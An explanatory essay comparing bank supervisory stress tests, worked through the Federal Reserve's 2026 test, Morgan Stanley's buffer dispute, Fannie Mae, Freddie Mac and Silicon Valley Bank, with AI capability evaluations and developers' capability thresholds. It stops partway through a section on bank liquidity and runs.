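# Why AI capability evaluations cannot compute losses the way bank stress tests do

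## What a bank stress test and an AI capability evaluation each measure

A bank stress test calculates how much money a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would still be sound afterwards. An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluations relevant here test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Regulators and companies use both kinds of test before trouble occurs, to decide whether a bank or a model can continue as it is or needs stronger protection first. The two are similar enough that Microsoft included banking among the older fields it consulted for advice on testing AI.

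### Capital and the CET1 ratio

A bank pays for what it owns partly with borrowed money and partly with money that belongs to its owners. The owners' part is its capital. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014) has a simple example, a bank with $100 in assets, $90 in debts and $10 in capital. If we suppose that the assets are of two kinds, the balance sheet has four lines:

| Line | Amount |
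|---|---|
| Government bonds (owned) | $20 |
| Loans to companies (owned) | $80 |
| Deposits and other borrowing (owed) | $90 |
| Capital (the owners' stake) | $10 |

Capital is what the bank owns minus what it owes. Suppose companies fail to repay $5 of their loans. The loans are now worth $75, the bank still owes $90, and capital drops to $5. The owners have lost half their stake, and the depositors have lost nothing. If the loss had been $11, the bank would be insolvent, because it would own $89 and owe $90.

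Capital absorbs a bank's losses because depositors and lenders have a right to a fixed sum, while shareholders get whatever remains. People often picture capital as a pot of money that the bank has put away, but Farag, Harland and Nixon call this misleading in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a primer for the Bank of England. *What is capital?*, the Bank of England's page for the general public, still describes capital as something banks "set aside".

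Banks know from past lending that a certain share of borrowers will default, and they charge enough interest to cover those losses without drawing on capital. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. Interest of slightly more than 5 percent on every loan covers the expected loss. Capital absorbs losses beyond that amount, such as when twelve borrowers default in a year. These unexpected losses are hard to predict because the economy can suffer a kind of shock that is missing from past data, or many borrowers can default at the same time.

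Ten dollars of capital goes further in a bank full of government bonds than in one full of doubtful loans, so regulators give each kind of asset a weight for its riskiness. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, an overview for Congress updated in July 2026, Treasury bonds have a weight of 0 percent, most first mortgages on homes 50 percent and most loans to companies 100 percent. Multiplying each asset by its weight and adding up the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets. For the bank in the table:

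Risk-weighted assets = (0% × $20) + (100% × $80) = $80

The strictest regulatory measure of capital is common equity tier 1, or CET1, which consists mainly of ordinary shares and of past profits that the bank has kept. Dividing it by risk-weighted assets gives the CET1 ratio. If all $10 of the bank's capital is of this kind, then:

CET1 ratio = $10 / $80 = 12.5%

After the $5 loss the ratio is 5/75, or 6.7 percent. US rules require at least 4.5 percent, and a bank that wants to pay dividends without restriction needs a further 2.5 points. (The largest banks need more.) At 6.7 percent our bank is above the minimum but short of the full 7 percent, so regulators would start to limit what it pays its shareholders. After a loss of $7 the ratio would be 4.1 percent, and the bank would have 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. The rule would force it to act while it still owned $3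 more than it owed.

Risk-weighted assets, the denominator of a bank's capital ratio, are a less reliable measure than they look. The Basel Committee, which writes international capital standards, conceded in *Finalising Basel III* (2017) that they varied from bank to bank by more than differences in risk could explain. Large banks may calculate some of the weights with their own models, and they have an incentive to keep them low. Weights set by regulators can also be wrong. The Congressional Research Service recounts that before 2008 banks bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight, and that the securities then lost far more than expected. Regulators therefore also apply a cruder ratio, of capital to total unweighted assets, as a backstop.

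### What a supervisory stress test asks

The CET1 ratio describes a bank's current condition. A supervisory stress test, which the regulator runs, estimates what the ratio would be under an adverse scenario. The scenario is a set of hypothetical events, such as a deep recession in which unemployment climbs to 10 percent and share and property prices collapse. It covers a stated period. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group in London, recommends three years in quarterly steps, which is also how often banks report their accounts.

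In the Microsoft project *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Kathryn Judge explains that the regulator writes the stress scenario, the bank supplies data on its loans and securities, and the regulator uses its own model to calculate how the bank would fare. If the bank would end up with too little capital, the regulator usually makes it build up more by holding back dividends or not buying back its shares. Banks also run tests with their own models, and regulators use these partly to judge how well a bank manages its risks.

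Regulators use the result to set a capital requirement for large American banks. Since 2020, each of these banks has needed a "stress capital buffer", which is enough CET1 capital above the minimum to cover its losses in the test and its dividends, and at least 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In the latest round, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tested 32 banks. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent in the simulation, according to *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

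US regulators ran the first of these tests in early 2009, during the financial crisis, with $700 billion of public money available for banks that fell short. Congress then required regular tests in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Other countries adopted the practice, including the United Kingdom, where the Bank of England now tests banks against its own scenarios.

### What a capability evaluation asks

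Current AI models are programs that have learned from huge amounts of data to produce text, computer code or other output. Their developers do not program each ability individually, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

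A capability evaluation gives a model tasks and scores its performance. Developers run these evaluations on their own models before release. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and independent evaluators, such as Apollo Research, also run them, but with less information than developers have. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal test results private, and that the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any the public can use. Bank regulators, by contrast, can compel a bank to report its loans.

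One common kind of task, the capture-the-flag exercise, comes from the training of computer security staff. The examiner hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a practice computer with a deliberate weakness, such as a website with a faulty login page. The model has to find the weakness, get in and copy the flag. Each flag is worth one point, so a set of 40 exercises gives a score from 0 to 40.

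The model's score depends on more than the model itself. The model only turns one text into another, so to attack the practice website it needs software that carries out its commands, shows it the results and keeps track of what it has already tried. This software, which supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness. Elicitation is the wider effort to bring out the model's best performance, and includes the wording of the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and any further training on similar problems. A model that fails to capture a flag when one tester allows a single short attempt may capture it when another tester allows twenty attempts and provides good tools. Both testers have measured the model correctly, but under different conditions, and it is not obvious which conditions a future criminal would match.

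Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and search for a model's weak points, can also depend on the make-up of the team, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. They add that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

A test result is useful only if it has some consequence, and AI developers have created capability thresholds, which resemble the banks' minimum ratio. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. In 2025, twelve companies published or revised safety frameworks, which set out how developers will manage the risks of more capable models, usually with such thresholds. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI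 must then have security controls and safeguards in place. It reaches "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new pathways to such harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

Most of these thresholds are written descriptions, and someone has to judge whether a model's scores meet them. In 2025 several developers applied their stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, in some cases because they could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed a threshold. A few frameworks use numerical thresholds. The developers xAI and Magic, for example, tie theirs to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. But a benchmark score measures performance on a test and gives little indication of how much harm would follow. Few frameworks set explicit limits on the risk itself, like those used in aviation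 and nuclear power.

### The claim in four parts

A capital requirement and a capability threshold both turn a test result into a duty to act. The supposed difference is in how the tester gets the result. A bank stress test takes the bank's recorded positions, applies a scenario to them, and calculates a loss in money and a capital ratio. We can call this chain of calculations loss arithmetic. According to the claim at issue, AI evaluations cannot copy it because they lack four things that a bank test has.

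1. A record of exposures. A bank has accounts that list its loans and securities, and regulators collect the details. Nobody has a list of everything a model can do. Testers discover abilities task by task, and they cannot try every use to which people will later put the model.

2. A model from scenario to loss. Experience of past recessions lets a regulator estimate how many borrowers will default if unemployment rises, and what the defaults will cost. No accepted calculation leads from 30 captured flags out of 40 to a number of hospitals without working computers. Some developers practise threat modelling, which maps the steps by which an ability could lead to harm, but a map of the steps still lacks the probabilities and the costs.

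3. A common unit. A defaulted mortgage and a fall in the price of a bond are both losses in dollars, so a bank can add them together. Developers assess biological weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers under separate headings, each with its own threshold, and no framework says how many cyberattacks are as bad as one epidemic.

4. A buffer that absorbs the loss. Capital takes the loss after it has happened, and the owners bear it before anyone else does. Safeguards on an AI model work at an earlier point: they make harm less likely, or limit how far it spreads. If they fail, the harm often falls on people who had no part in building or using the model, and no reserve stands ready that anyone has sized to cover it.

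The four depend on one another. A regulator can say that a bank needs $3 more capital only because a model has estimated the loss, and the loss and the capital are both in dollars. Without a unit, nobody could say how large a buffer should be, even if somebody were willing to pay for one.

This contrast makes bank stress tests look more reliable than they are. Banks' accounts, models and risk weights all depend on judgement, and some of those judgements have been badly wrong. The calculation missed the losses that brought down the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and later those of Silicon Valley Bank. The European Central Bank has also run stress tests without the usual loss calculation. In AI, researchers have begun to estimate how much harm a given ability would add, which is the step that AI evaluation is supposed to lack. Whether the four differences are of kind or only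 of degree therefore depends on how well each holds up in particular cases, and the bank cases can be evidence against the contrast as well as for it.

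## The Federal Reserve's 2026 test: from a loan book to a capital ratio

The Federal Reserve (Fed) publishes enough of its annual test for an outsider to trace the calculation for a single bank from its loans to its capital ratio. Capital One is a convenient example because more than half of its lending is on credit cards, it reports no trading losses, and projected card losses explain most of its result.

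### The scenario and the loan data

The Fed begins by choosing a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rises by 5.5 points to 10 percent and the economy shrinks by 4.6 percent from peak to trough. House prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent. Short-term interest rates drop almost to zero, while companies with middling credit ratings pay 5.7 points more than the government to borrow.

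The Fed changes the assumptions every year. The 2025 scenario had the same 10 percent unemployment, a deeper fall in output (7.8 percent) and a milder fall in commercial property prices (30 percent). The Fed attributes the differences to changes in the economy and to its policy of designing scenarios to counter the economic cycle. A bank with many loans on office buildings could therefore do worse in 2026 than in 2025 without making any new loans.

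The banks supply the other input, detailed data on their loans, securities and trading positions. For some kinds of consumer lending, they report individual loans every month. According to the Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025), the Fed generally fits its models to the records of many banks at once, so two banks with the same portfolio get the same projected loss on it. The Fed also assumes that each bank's balance sheet stays the same size throughout the test, although a bank might well lend less in a real recession. The 2026 test covers the nine quarters from January 2026 to March 2028. The Fed ran it with the 2025 models, apart from a few changes.

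### The expected loss on a loan

For most kinds of loan, including mortgages, company loans, car loans and credit cards, the Fed calculates the loss in each quarter with one formula:

Expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the chance that the borrower stops paying. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank does not recover, and exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes when payments stop.

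Suppose a bank has lent $200,000 on a house worth $250,000. In normal times a default costs it almost nothing, because it can sell the house and recover the whole debt. In the 2026 scenario the house loses 30 percent of its value and is worth $175,000. A default now costs the bank $25,000, or 12.5 percent of the debt, even before legal fees. If the recession also raises the borrower's probability of default to 8 percent, the expected loss is:

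8% × 12.5% × $200,000 = $2,000

The bank will lose either nothing or $25,000 on this loan. But if it has 1,000 such loans, about 80 of the borrowers will default and it will lose about $2 million, or $2,000 a loan. The formula is useful to a bank because it has many similar loans and a long record of how similar borrowers behaved. The main complication is that a recession hits all the borrowers together, so the Fed's scenario assumes a recession first, and the Fed estimates the probability of default within it. There is no comparable set of past cases for serious harm from AI, though two Federal Reserve economists have tried to adapt the formula to AI agents.

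Credit cards are riskier than mortgages because the bank has no house to sell and because customers in difficulty tend to borrow more on the card before they stop paying. Suppose a customer owes $5,000 and will owe $6,000 by the time of default. With a 20 percent probability of default and an 80 percent loss given default, the expected loss is $960. The Fed expresses losses as a percentage of the average outstanding balance, so if the balance stays near $5,000, the loss rate is about 19 percent. Across all 32 banks in the 2026 test, the Fed projects losses of 1.5 percent on first mortgages and 17.1 percent on credit cards.

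For a few categories, such as student loans and small-business loans, the Fed uses a simpler method. It looks at how much banks wrote off in the past, minus later recoveries, and how that amount moved with the economy, rather than estimating the three parts of the formula separately.

### Capital One, line by line

The Federal Reserve's *Appendix A* projects that Capital One would lose 21.8 percent of its card balances, or $55.7 billion, over the nine quarters of the test. These figures imply average card balances of about $256 billion. Losses on company loans, commercial property, car loans and other lending bring the total to $77.7 billion.

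The bank also keeps earning money during the recession. Credit cards carry high interest rates, and the interest income absorbs losses before capital does. Capital One's full calculation is as follows.

| Capital One, nine quarters | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Interest received minus interest paid | 109.6 |
| Other income | 26.0 |
| Expenses | −70.8 |
| **Revenue before provisions** | **64.8** |
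| Provisions for loan losses | −78.3 |
| Losses on securities | −0.3 |
| Other losses | −0.1 |
| **Income before tax** | **−13.9** |

A bank keeps an allowance in its accounts for loans it expects to go bad, and it builds the allowance through provisions, which are charges against income. Provisions are slightly larger than the loan losses because they have to cover the losses of the nine quarters and still leave an adequate allowance at the end.

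The last step is from income to capital. At the start, Capital One had a CET1 ratio of 14.3 percent on risk-weighted assets of $511.8 billion, or about $73 billion of CET1 capital. At the end, it has 11.2 percent of $505.5 billion, or about $57 billion. Capital has fallen by nearly $17 billion, which is more than the $13.9 billion loss before tax. Although a loss reduces a company's tax bill, capital can fall by more than the pre-tax loss because the Fed also deducts payments to holders of preferred shares, and the rules limit how far a bank can count future tax savings as capital. The published tables do not itemise these adjustments, so an outsider can check the arithmetic only as far as income before tax.

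Capital One's lowest ratio during the test is 11.0 percent, and the low point is the figure that counts for its capital requirement. The exact rule, in the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley’s preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025), is that the stress capital buffer equals the larger of 2.5 percent and this sum:

(starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends on common stock, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets

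For Capital One, the first part is 14.3 − 11.0 = 3.3 points. In an ordinary year, the Fed would add the dividends to get the bank's new buffer.

A high loss rate does not always produce a large fall in capital. Synchrony, another card lender, loses 20.7 percent of its loans, the highest rate of any bank in the test, but its CET1 ratio falls only from 12.6 to 12.5 percent. It earns $25.5 billion of revenue before provisions and needs $16.7 billion of provisions, so it makes a profit during the recession. A regulator who knew only the two banks' loss rates would have expected them to fare about equally.

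### Why the ratio dips when the banks break even

The 32 banks lose $708 billion in total. Loans account for $625 billion of this, including $203 billion on credit cards and $158 billion on lending to companies. Another $39 billion comes mainly from private equity and loans that banks carry at market value. Trading and the failure of trading partners account for $37 billion, and securities for $7 billion.

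The banks' $719 billion of revenue before provisions exceeds these losses by $11 billion. They need about $10 billion of that to top up their allowances, which leaves a combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion over the nine quarters. Their CET1 ratio still drops from 12.8 to 11.2 percent during that period.

The ratio dips because the losses come earlier than the revenue. For example, a bank might earn $10 every quarter and record losses of $20 in each of the first four quarters and $2 in each of the next five. Over the nine quarters it earns $90 and loses $90, so it breaks even, but at the end of the fourth quarter it is $40 down. In the 2026 test the combined ratio also reaches its low in the fourth quarter, when the banks have roughly $200 billion less capital than they started with. The ratio recovers to 12.7 percent by the end.

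Two rules in the Fed's methodology bring losses forward. The Fed assumes that a sudden market shock, and the default of each trading bank's largest counterparty, both strike in the first quarter. It chose this timing because markets can collapse without warning, and because the damage then shows in a trading bank's ratio throughout the test. The other rule concerns provisions. At the end of every quarter, a bank's allowance must cover the loan losses of the next four quarters. Moving forward one quarter drops one quarter's losses from the allowance and adds another's, a year ahead:

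Provision in quarter 1 = losses in quarter 1 + (losses in quarter 5 − losses in quarter 1) = losses in quarter 5

In effect the bank records its loan losses about a year before they happen, so the Fed has to project 13 quarters of losses for a nine-quarter test. But if a bank's own allowance was too small for the scenario at the start, the Fed spreads the shortfall evenly over the nine quarters, which delays some of the losses.

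Some items outside pre-tax income also change capital. Taxes and payments on preferred shares reduce it. At some banks, mostly the largest, the fall in interest rates raises the value of the bonds they own, which adds $43 billion to capital.

It makes sense to base the requirement on the lowest capital ratio, because a bank can fail in the fourth quarter regardless of what it would have earned in the eighth. The banks' results also differ widely, which the combined figures don't show, and one bank's profits cannot cover another's losses. Seventeen of the 32 banks lose money over the nine quarters. First Citizens loses $8.2 billion and its ratio falls from 11.2 to 6.7 percent, while Goldman Sachs earns $17.1 billion.

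The combined fall of 1.6 points is smaller than in other recent years, even though projected loan losses went up in 2026. Losses rose because banks had lent about 10 percent more during 2025 and parts of the scenario were harsher. Higher interest income helped to offset them, so the smaller fall does not mean that the banks' loans have become safer. The Fed notes that its models project more income under stress when banks have recently earned more, so a good year in the real economy makes the hypothetical recession easier for banks to survive.

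The Fed tested the trading positions banks held on October 17, 2025, and acknowledges that a different date could have given different losses. The results of a bank test, like those of a capability evaluation, depend partly on the conditions the tester sets. The difference is that the Fed sets the same conditions for every bank and publishes the main ones.

### Ten banks with the same loss rate

In the table of loss rates, ten banks have the same rate for credit cards, 17.4 percent: First Citizens, HSBC, Huntington, KeyCorp, M&T, PNC, RBC, Santander, UBS and Wells Fargo. Their customers are unlikely to be equally risky to the nearest tenth of a percent.

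The methodology contains a likely reason. A bank must send the Fed detailed data on every portfolio large enough to count as material, a threshold that varies with the bank's size and complexity. For a smaller portfolio, the bank can choose not to report this data, and the Fed then applies the median loss rate of the banks that have material portfolios of the same kind.

This rule fits most of the ten. Card losses are $0.2 billion or less at First Citizens, HSBC, Huntington, KeyCorp, M&T, RBC and Santander, and $1.1 billion at PNC, compared with $55.7 billion at Capital One. Some other banks with small card businesses, such as BMO and Regions, have their own loss rates, as we would expect if they had chosen to send the data.

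This explanation does not fit perfectly. The 15 other banks with card loans have a median loss rate of 16.5 percent, nearly a percentage point below 17.4 percent. The Fed may have calculated its median from a different group of banks, or before adjusting some banks' figures for agreements with business partners to share card losses. The explanation also does not easily account for Wells Fargo, which is one of the largest lenders in the test. Its own modelled rate could have been 17.4 percent by coincidence. The Fed does not name the banks to which it applied the rule, so the explanation remains an inference, though a fairly strong one.

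If a bank's data are still deficient after the Fed has asked for corrections, the Fed applies a harsher rule and assumes a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of the rates at other banks. For cards in 2026 that would be above 21 percent, so it cannot be the rate the ten banks share. The rule makes poor records cost a bank capital, which gives the bank a reason to improve them.

So even the record of exposures, the first of the four things that AI evaluation is supposed to lack, has gaps. The Fed can fill them because it can see from a bank's accounts how much customers owe on their cards, even when it has no details about the customers, and it has full data on the same product at other banks. An AI evaluator who has not tested a model for some ability has no balance to multiply by a median. Scores from other models might suggest one, but they are a doubtful guide to a model more capable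 than any of them.

### Morgan Stanley disputes its result

A bank that thinks the Fed has miscalculated can ask it to reconsider. In June 2025 the Fed gave the investment bank Morgan Stanley a preliminary stress capital buffer of 5.1 percent. Morgan Stanley objected in July and added a supplement in September, making 14 arguments in total, most of them about particular lines of the calculation. Fed staff who had not helped build or run the models reviewed the arguments. The Fed accepted two and cut the buffer to 4.3 percent.

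One of the successful arguments concerned loans that Morgan Stanley carries at market value. The bank calculated that the Fed's projected loss on them would require credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, to widen by nearly ten times as much as they ever had in a single quarter. The Federal Reserve (2025) agreed that its estimate was too conservative, partly because the mix of loans was unusual. It instead used milder assumptions based on past losses at Morgan Stanley and other large banks.

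Morgan Stanley's other argument was about the default of its largest counterparty, the trading partner whose failure would cost it most. The model assumes that a bank recovers only 10 percent of what such a counterparty owes, and Morgan Stanley wanted a higher figure. The Fed kept the 10 percent but decided that this counterparty, whose name it left out of the published letter, resembled the governments and international bodies that the model already exempts. It therefore used the bank's second-largest counterparty instead.

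The Fed was less receptive to the claim that its models did not suit Morgan Stanley's business. The bank pointed out that its financial advisers earn a share of revenue, so their pay falls automatically in a downturn. It also objected that the Fed estimates losses from fraud, lawsuits and similar events largely from a bank's total assets, regardless of its type of business or internal controls. In both cases the Fed answered that the model had worked as intended, which is a narrower claim than saying it was right about Morgan Stanley. The Fed wants to use the same model for every bank so that it can compare them, which means the model will be somewhat wrong about unusual banks. A model can also work as intended and still be badly wrong, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

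The 0.8-point reduction is worth about $4.4 billion of capital, based on the bank's risk-weighted assets at the end of 2025. It made little immediate difference to how safely Morgan Stanley could operate. The bank's total CET1 requirement with the lower buffer was 11.8 percent, according to Morgan Stanley (2025), and it already had 15.0 percent.

The dispute did change the test for every other bank, because the Federal Reserve adopted a general version of both corrections in its 2026 methodology. The model for loans at market value now assumes that a bank loses 50 percent of its exposure when a borrower defaults, and that company borrowers draw 65 percent of their unused credit lines. The counterparty model now exempts any government that banks themselves rate at the equivalent of AA− or better.

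Morgan Stanley could contest its result because the result is a sum. It could point to an item that was too large, and the Fed could replace that item and recalculate the ratio. An AI developer could likewise dispute one of the tests behind a judgement that its model has reached a "High" level of capability, but there is no formula for turning the corrected score into a new judgement.

The Fed has also found mistakes without a bank's help. On the day it announced the 2025 results, it corrected its 2024 results because of modest errors in its projected losses on company loans and mortgages (Federal Reserve, 2025). The corrections did not change the combined fall in capital.

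### The proposal to publish the models

Morgan Stanley had to argue partly from its own understanding of the Fed's models, because the Fed had described them without publishing them in full. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose its models and invite comment on them, and to do the same with each year's scenario before using it. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register in November (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Fed also published documents on its models of credit, market and operational risk, its revenue projections, and how it combines these into a capital ratio. An April 2025 proposal would average each bank's results over two years so that its capital requirement changed less from year to year.

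Publishing the formula should make its errors easier to find. It could also make the test easier to pass, because banks could move money into assets whose risk the formula understates, as they did with risk weights before 2008.

The Fed extended the deadline for comments by a month, to February 21, 2026. On February 4 it voted to run the 2026 test but leave every bank's stress capital buffer unchanged until 2027. In its letter to Morgan Stanley, it explained that it did not want to set requirements with models that the public was still commenting on. It was still reviewing the comments on both proposals when it published the 2026 results. Capital One's fall of 3.3 points therefore does not affect its requirement for now, and Morgan Stanley keeps its buffer of 4.3 percent.

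## Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Silicon Valley Bank: when the bank calculation missed the loss

A regulator can do every step of a stress test correctly and still get a badly wrong answer. In 2008 two American mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, became insolvent within months of passing a stress test that Congress had required. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with a capital ratio far above the minimum. In both cases the regulators had detailed records of what the companies owned, so the failures show the limits of calculating losses from known positions.

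### A test that both mortgage companies passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for a fee, and they bear the loss if a borrower defaults. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages.

In 1992 Congress created a regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set a capital requirement with a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test, which came into force in 2002. The companies needed enough capital to survive ten years of stress from mortgage defaults and large changes in interest rates, plus another 30 percent for management and operational risks. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) recall in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that three prominent economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, wrote in 2002 that a company meeting this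 standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters to June 2008. The requirement was low. Freddie Mac's stayed below 2 percent of assets from 2003 to 2007, while a separate legal minimum that ignored differences in risk was between 3 and 4.5 percent. On September 6, 2008, the government took control of both companies, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

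Some of the records were wrong too. In 2005 OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts, and the corrected figures showed that the company had been below the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003. But that was years before the collapse, and Frame and colleagues attribute the test's failure to other causes.

### Parameters from an older mortgage market

A model of mortgage defaults contains parameters, numbers that set how strongly one thing affects another, such as how much a small down payment raises the risk of default. OFHEO estimated its parameters from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never estimated them again.

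The mortgage market changed in the meantime. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90 percent of their house's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60 percent. Frame and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from 2001 to 2008 and found that the first group was 16 times as likely to default as the second.

The researchers gave OFHEO's model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, to separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario. At the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5 percent of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business, would default within two years. About 2 percent actually did, and the figure rose to 2.5 percent in 2008. The regulator would therefore have badly underestimated defaults even if it had predicted house prices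 perfectly.

OFHEO could have avoided much of this error with data available at the time. Re-estimating the model's parameters every quarter from the previous seven years of data cuts the errors after 2006 by about half. Frame and colleagues improved the forecasts further by adding variables that OFHEO's model lacked. Local unemployment and local house prices helped most. Credit scores and whether the lender had checked the borrower's income made little difference, although people often blame the crisis on lending without such checks. But the researchers chose these variables with hindsight, and their extended model predicted too many defaults between 2008 and 2010.

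### A mild scenario, and loans that did not yet exist

The law required OFHEO to relate its scenario to the worst mortgage losses that any sizeable region had suffered. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and based the scenario's house prices on prices in that region over the following decade. Prices in the scenario rise by 2 percent over the first ten quarters and later fall by 11 percent from their peak, compared with a fall of almost 18 percent in the real crisis.

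Suppose someone buys a house for $200,000 with a loan of $180,000. In OFHEO's scenario, the house's value rises to $204,000 and then falls to about $182,000, so a sale would still cover the loan even if the borrower had repaid nothing. If its value instead falls 18 percent straight away, the house is worth $164,000, and a default costs the lender $16,000 before legal fees.

The timing of a fall in house prices matters as well as its size, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. OFHEO assumed that prices would rise during those years. Frame and colleagues criticise this assumption but are less critical of the 11 percent figure. A national fall as large as the real one was unprecedented in the price records, and credit rating agencies did not foresee it either. A regulator could always pick a scenario so severe that no company could fail after passing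 it, but the capital required might cost more than the failures it prevented.

The test also left out new business, because it covered only the mortgages that the companies already owned or guaranteed on the day of the test. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, when house prices were near their peak. A test run in 2005 could not have included any of these loans.

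This omission limits how much a better model could have helped. Even with the improved model and the true path of house prices, the calculation implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible because lending standards had changed only modestly in the meantime. But including new business requires guessing how much a company will lend, and to whom. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, advised OFHEO against it because the guesses would be speculative.

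### Why OFHEO left the model alone

Congress had required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO therefore published every equation and parameter, partly so that the two companies could calculate their capital requirements in advance. A material change to the model would then have needed a new proposal, public comment and republication.

A change would also have been politically difficult. Between 1998 and 2007 the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial 2005 budget required that its director be replaced before it could spend the money. Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO's staff were naturally reluctant to propose changes that might hurt the companies. Full disclosure also let the companies treat the test as a compliance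 exercise, and would have allowed them to take risks that the model captured poorly.

The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one, with Governor Barr dissenting, to propose publishing the Fed's models and inviting comment on them, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The proposal raises a similar problem, because the Fed might take longer to replace an outdated parameter even if outsiders spot it. OFHEO's political weakness made the problem worse in its case, so its experience does not show that every published model will go stale.

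### Silicon Valley Bank's missing bond losses

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low and its customers had plenty of cash to deposit. It put much of this money in long-term bonds and similar securities. Most had government backing, so the main danger was that interest rates would rise, not that borrowers would fail to pay.

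Suppose a bank pays $100 for a bond that pays $2 a year for ten years and then returns the $100. If interest rates rise and new ten-year bonds pay $4 a year, buyers will pay only about $84 for the old one. The bank then has an unrealised loss of about $16, which is realised only if it sells. If it waits ten years, it gets its $100 back, but it earns less interest than it could have elsewhere.

Accounting rules treat such losses differently depending on what the bank says it will do with the bond. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures, and is able to, can classify it as "held to maturity" and record it at roughly what it paid. It records an "available for sale" bond at its market price, so an unrealised loss reduces shareholders' equity. SVB had used an option in the capital rules to leave these available-for-sale losses out of its regulatory capital, so unrealised losses on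 either kind of bond did not affect its CET1 ratio.

The Federal Reserve has calculated how much the option added to SVB's capital at the end of 2022. SVB's available-for-sale securities had cost $28.6 billion and had a market value of $26.1 billion, a loss of $2.5 billion, or $1.9 billion after tax. Counting that loss would have reduced SVB's CET1 capital from $13.7 billion to $11.8 billion and its CET1 ratio from 12.1 percent to 10.4 percent.

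The held-to-maturity securities were the larger problem. SVB had $91 billion of them in its accounts, and they were worth $15 billion less than that, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. We can extend the Fed's calculation to include them. With the same allowance for tax, the $15 billion loss takes about $11.1 billion from capital:

$13.7 billion − $1.9 billion − $11.1 billion = $0.7 billion

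That is about 0.6 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, compared with a minimum of 4.5 percent. With the same securities on the same day, the bank's CET1 ratio was 12.1, 10.4 or 0.6 percent, depending on which losses the calculation included.

If SVB's depositors had left their money in place, the bank could have held the bonds to maturity and never realised the loss, so the lowest figure is not simply the true one. The accounting rule was reasonable on the assumption that the bank could wait.

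Banks publish their unrealised losses every quarter, but very few share analysts recommended selling SVB's stock before it failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023). In June 2022, an internal Fed report listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to CET1 capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a chapter of its review of the failure. In August, Fed supervisors still gave SVB's capital their highest rating.

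A stricter rule on available-for-sale securities might have made little difference. Before regulators relaxed the capital rules in 2019, a bank like SVB would have had to count losses on those securities. But SVB's capital ratio would still have been 10.4 percent, well above the 6.5 percent that US rules require of a "well capitalized" bank. About 85 percent of its losses were on held-to-maturity securities, which the older rule also left out.

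### Why a run is not a loss of capital

Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay what it owes when people ask for it. A bank can have plenty of capital and still run out of cash, because it lends for years at a time and depositors can ask for their money back at any time.

The example bank from the beginning has $20 in government bonds, $80 in loans, $90 in deposits and other borrowing, and $10 in capital. If depositors withdraw $20, the bank can pay them by selling all its bonds at full price. It then has $80 in loans and owes $70, so its capital is still $10 and it has lost nothing.

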